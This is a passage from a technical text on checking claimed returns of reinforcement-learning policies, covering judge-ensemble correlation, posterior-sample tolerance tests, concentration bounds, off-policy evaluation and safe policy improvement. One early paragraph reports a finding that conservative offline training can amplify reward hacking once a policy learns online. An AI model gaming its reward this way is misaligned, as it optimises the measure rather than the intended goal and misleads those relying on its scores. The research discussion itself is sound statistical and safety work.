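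If judges' errors have an average correlation of η, J judges are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)η) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/η, however many judges are added, a limit that *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also derives. In tests by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

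They also used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems with known correct answers. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 36.7% of the problems. The answers came from one small model that was rarely right, so the comparison may differ for stronger models.

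Caution during one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a policy close to the original model in offline training can amplify reward hacking when the policy later learns online and moves to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This runs against the common assumption that such a policy will be safer online.

Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of the answer. Random noise in that evidence looks like a shared error, but two outside measures can correct for the noise if their errors are independent. Good outside measures are hard to find where answers have no exact check. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from outside the ensemble and found that the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

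## Checking a finished policy and the claim made for it

Whichever objective produced a policy, its owner should check the promised return y separately before relying on it. The check has five steps:

1. Fix the policy, the promised return y, the permitted failure probability δ and the policy it would replace.
2. Obtain models or data that had no influence on the choice of the policy.
3. Compute a lower bound on the policy's return from them.
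4. Compare the new policy with the one now in use.
5. Deploy the new policy if it passes. Otherwise, collect more data and test again, or keep the old policy.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) automates these steps. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the logged episodes to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of trying the runner-up. If each test has an error probability of δ, testing two policies on the same data could raise the probability of approving a bad one to 2δ.

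The probability of error adds up over repeated rounds of testing in the same way. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) gave 2δ as the bound on the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds, which its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected to kδ. An owner who may test up to five times and wants 95% confidence overall should therefore set δ to 1% in each test.

### Fresh models from the posterior

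With a posterior over models, getting new test models takes only computing time. We draw them from the posterior, compute the policy's return in each and count the returns below y. If none of 59 returns is below y, then with 95% confidence, a model drawn from the posterior has at most a 5% chance of giving a return below y. If that chance were more than 5%, each draw would give a return of at least y with probability less than 0.95, and all 59 would do so with probability less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485.

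This is the simplest case of a rule that Wilks published in 1941. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula, which also allows some returns below y if the sample is larger. The last two columns show how often a correct claim passes:

| Fresh models | Returns allowed below y | Passes if 2% of the posterior is below y | Passes if 4% is below y |
|---|---|---|---|
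| 59 | 0 | 30% | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 40% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 38 | over 99% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 463 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the rare case, policy A returns 10 with probability 0.96, so the claim "at least 10 with probability 95%" is correct. The claim would still fail a test with 59 models 91% of the time. A failure in a small test is therefore weak evidence against a claim, and the best response is to draw more models.

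The lowest of 59 returns also depends heavily on luck. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) repeats a 59-run test 1,000 times and points out that each new sample has an even chance of a more extreme result than the one before. If an owner draws up to ten sets of 59 and stops when one passes, a policy that falls short in just over 5% of the posterior has a 39% chance of being approved. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes that allowing some values beyond the limit makes the estimate steadier but requires a larger sample.

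The 59-model test involves two probabilities, one over the posterior and one over the random draw of models. If a single combined probability is enough, the test needs only 19 models. Given the data, the true model is also a draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any place when all 20 are ranked by return. The lowest of the 19 returns is therefore a valid y with probability at least 95%, averaged over the possible draws.

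All these rules require models that we did not use to choose the policy. Suppose we search through 1,000 policies, each of which falls below y in 10% of the posterior. One such policy has only a 0.2% chance of passing 59 models. But if we score all 1,000 on the same 59 models and the policies' failures are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one passes.

### Test episodes

If the policy can run for a while in the real environment, the check needs no prior. Scale the realised returns so that they lie between 0 and 1. For n independent episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

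ρ(π, P*) ≥ average of the returns − √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 500 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.055 of the range of possible returns, or about $1,100 if a season's profit can range from −$5,000 to $15,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. The limits of the range must come from knowledge of the problem, because the lowest return observed so far may not be the lowest possible.

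A t-test usually gives a smaller margin, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues compared several bounds on data with a long upper tail, allowing an error rate of 5%. Their own concentration inequality, which doesn't assume normality, never failed in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. A bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the distribution of the average, had an error rate near 5% at all sample sizes.

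Rare disasters give a policy's return a long lower tail, which is more dangerous for a lower bound than a long upper tail. Suppose an episode returns 0 with probability 1/200 and 1 otherwise. There is an 8% chance that 500 episodes contain no disaster. The t-test then gives a lower bound of 1, above the true mean return of 0.995, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.945.

Test episodes in a simulator bound the return only in that simulator. The grower gets one episode per field each season, so collecting 500 real test episodes would take 500 fields or 500 years.

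### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Sometimes the only evidence is a log from the old policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a lower bound from such a log without a model of the environment. They multiply each episode's return by an importance weight, which measures how much more likely the new policy π was to take the recorded actions than the old policy π_B:

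X = (return of the episode) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_B(aₜ | sₜ), multiplying over the steps t.

The expected value of X equals the new policy's return if the old policy has some chance of taking each action the new one might take. If the old policy never takes some of those actions, the expected value of X can be too low, but the lower bound remains valid when returns are scaled to be at least 0.

The difficulty is variance. Suppose the old policy tosses a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, while the new policy's choices are fixed. About one logged episode in a million matches the new policy at every step. That episode has a weight of about a million, and all others have weight 0. A log of 100,000 episodes would contain no match 91% of the time, and the estimated return would then be 0.

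Thomas and colleagues cap X at a threshold c. This can only lower its mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also one on the return. With V the sample variance of the capped values, the bound is

average of min(X, c) − 7c log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V log(2/δ) / n ).

A low cap discards real return, and a high one increases the second term. The cap also has to be independent of the data used to compute the bound, so it is chosen with a twentieth of the episodes and the rest are used for the bound.

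They tested the bound on a version of Mountain Car, a standard control problem, with 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The largest possible X was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316. The scaled return must lie between 0 and 1, and the average of X was 0.191.

| Method | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Capped values | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
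| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two rule out nothing.

A second test used a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's data. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor. With 2 million episodes, the bound for a new policy was 0.077, a gain Thomas and colleagues thought too small to justify the cost of switching. They collected 3 million more episodes with the old policy, which raised the bound to 0.0803, and then deployed the new one. An owner would follow the same procedure, but each check should have used a smaller δ because checking a 95% bound twice can double the probability of error.

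### Newer bounds from logged data

Capping is still in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes newer bounds that smooth the weights with a logarithm and remain valid when the user relies on them to select a policy. Methods that exploit the Markov property can avoid multiplying ratios over a long episode by reweighting states according to how often each policy visits them. The best achievable variance then grows polynomially with episode length instead of exponentially.

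For one-step problems, *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives bounds from a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the weighted rewards will exceed a proposed mean m, at odds that are fair if m is correct. If the odds are fair, the gambler's money reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. We can therefore reject every m for which the money reaches 1/δ, and the lowest remaining m is the lower bound.

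The grower's log is a single episode, so importance weighting of whole episodes would produce only one value of X. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead puts a ball around the distribution of observed transitions and takes the worst case within it. Unlike the simulator balls described earlier, this one has a radius tied to a confidence level. With T transitions and radius κ, the failure probability is roughly exp(−κT), and no estimator with the same failure probability gives a less cautious bound. For 300 transitions and a radius of 0.01, the failure probability is about 5%. But the result is asymptotic, so the actual probability at T = 300 could be quite different.

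*PERRY* (2025) adds synthetic data to the log and computes confidence intervals from both. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a method for controlling flexible bus routes, trains a neural network on high-confidence bounds and then uses it to improve the policy. If training pushes a bound upwards, the bound has been used to choose the policy, so the final claim needs episodes that the training never used. The same applies to *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), which estimates a lower bound on a separate test set while the policy is still learning, because stopping when that bound is highest uses the test set to choose the policy.

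### Comparing the new policy with the old one

A policy can be better than the current one even if its own return is very uncertain. A common test accepts the new policy only if its worst return over the uncertainty set exceeds the old policy's best return over the same set. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show how much this can reject:

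| | Good model | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Old policy | 10 | −10 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it. The test would also reject the old policy if that policy were compared with itself.

Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies within each model, and look for

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ].

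The result is never below zero, because keeping the old policy gives zero. However, the problem is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, because the same worst-case model must apply to both policies. The approximation treats the transitions under the old policy as known exactly, which makes that policy's return constant and reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. This is reasonable if the log contains plenty of data on the old policy's actions, but any errors in those transitions can invalidate the guarantee.

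Comparing two finished policies is much easier with posterior samples. In each freshly sampled model, we subtract the old policy's return from the new policy's return. If none of 59 differences is negative, then with 95% confidence the new policy is worse in at most 5% of the posterior. In the example above, all the differences would be 1.

### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, combine the two policies. Their method, SPIBB, sets a threshold N and works as follows:

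1. For every state and action with fewer than N observations, copy the old policy's probability of taking that action.
2. In each state, give the remaining probability to the best of the well-observed actions, according to the estimated model.
3. Recompute the values and repeat until the policy stops changing.

With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by at most

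ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2SA · 2^S/δ) ) − (estimated gain over the old policy),

where V is here the largest possible size of a return. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 128, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this test.

The evidence for SPIBB's safety comes from experiments, with up to 100,000 random datasets per setting. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues judged safety by the average return over the worst 1% of runs, and SPIBB with N = 20 was safe by this measure. A competing method that penalises rarely tried actions had one of the highest mean returns, but its worst runs on small datasets returned less than the old policy. The robust MDP did even worse. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

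SPIBB assumes that the old policy generated the log. When a random policy generated it instead, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 episodes. Safety therefore depends on the threshold, which an owner with only one dataset can't tune by testing it on 100,000 others.

### Average scores over perturbed simulators

Many papers support a claim of robustness with average scores in simulators with altered physics, but such an average is not a guarantee about return. Suppose we run policy A in 1,000 perturbed simulators, with p = 1 in 800 and p = 0 in the other 200. Its average return is 8.2, but its return is 1 in the 200 simulators where p = 0. Running more simulators would give a more precise estimate of the average but would not make a return of 1 less likely.

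Replacing the average with a low quantile would solve only part of the problem. A 5% quantile depends on how often and how strongly the experimenter chose to perturb the physics, so it applies to the next site only if real sites vary in the same way.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) note that existing methods for training one policy across many sampled environments give no theoretical guarantee for new environments, either on average or in bad cases. To provide one, they sample environments from the distribution that matters, for example by flying a drone on different days, then train the policy on some and verify it on the rest. They observe only a limited number of runs in each environment, so they first compute a lower bound on the policy's return there.

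A simple version of this idea needs 72 verification environments. The user computes a lower bound on the policy's return in each one, with a failure probability of at most 0.025/72, and reports the lowest bound as y. With 95% confidence, the policy then returns at least y in at least 95% of environments from the same distribution. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a more general result that lets the user discard the worst few environments. Discarding them raises y, but it also raises the share of environments in which the return may fall below y.

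### Signs that a bound is wrong or useless

If the same samples are used to choose a policy and to test it, its score drops on fresh samples, an effect related to post-decision surprise. The harm depends on how conservative the bound is. Thomas and colleagues recommend a version of their improvement algorithm that reuses test episodes over several rounds, because they expect the bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the bias. In their experiments, this version wrongly approved policies less than 0.6% of the time. The 59-model rule has no such margin to offset the bias.

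Fresh models from the posterior cannot reveal a wrong prior, because they all come from it. In the one-step tests by Petrik and Russell, the true model also came from the prior that the methods used, so the violation rates there do not cover this error either. One way to look for it is to recompute y with another reasonable prior. Suppose policy A kept earning in all of its first n trials. The table gives the return that A reaches with posterior probability 95%:

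| Prior for p | n = 10 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| As if 19 earlier trials had succeeded | 5.4 | 8.9 |

With 10 trials, the prior decides whether A beats policy B, which returns 4. With 200, it hardly matters.

The whole family of models can be wrong too, as with the exponential growth assumed in the pest problem. In held-out transitions from high pest levels, growth would be consistently below the forecasts. The owner can then fit a second family, such as logistic growth, and test the policy on samples from both.

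If the environment changes over time, a random split of the log won't reveal it, because both parts mix old and new conditions. Choosing the policy on earlier seasons and testing it on the latest one is more likely to show the change. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become approximate if the environment changes, and mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. Monitoring therefore has to continue after deployment.

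A valid lower bound on return is useless if it is no higher than the bound we had without data. More data help most when they come from the states the new policy visits. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating one policy requires data only along that policy's path, and so takes less data than finding the best policy.
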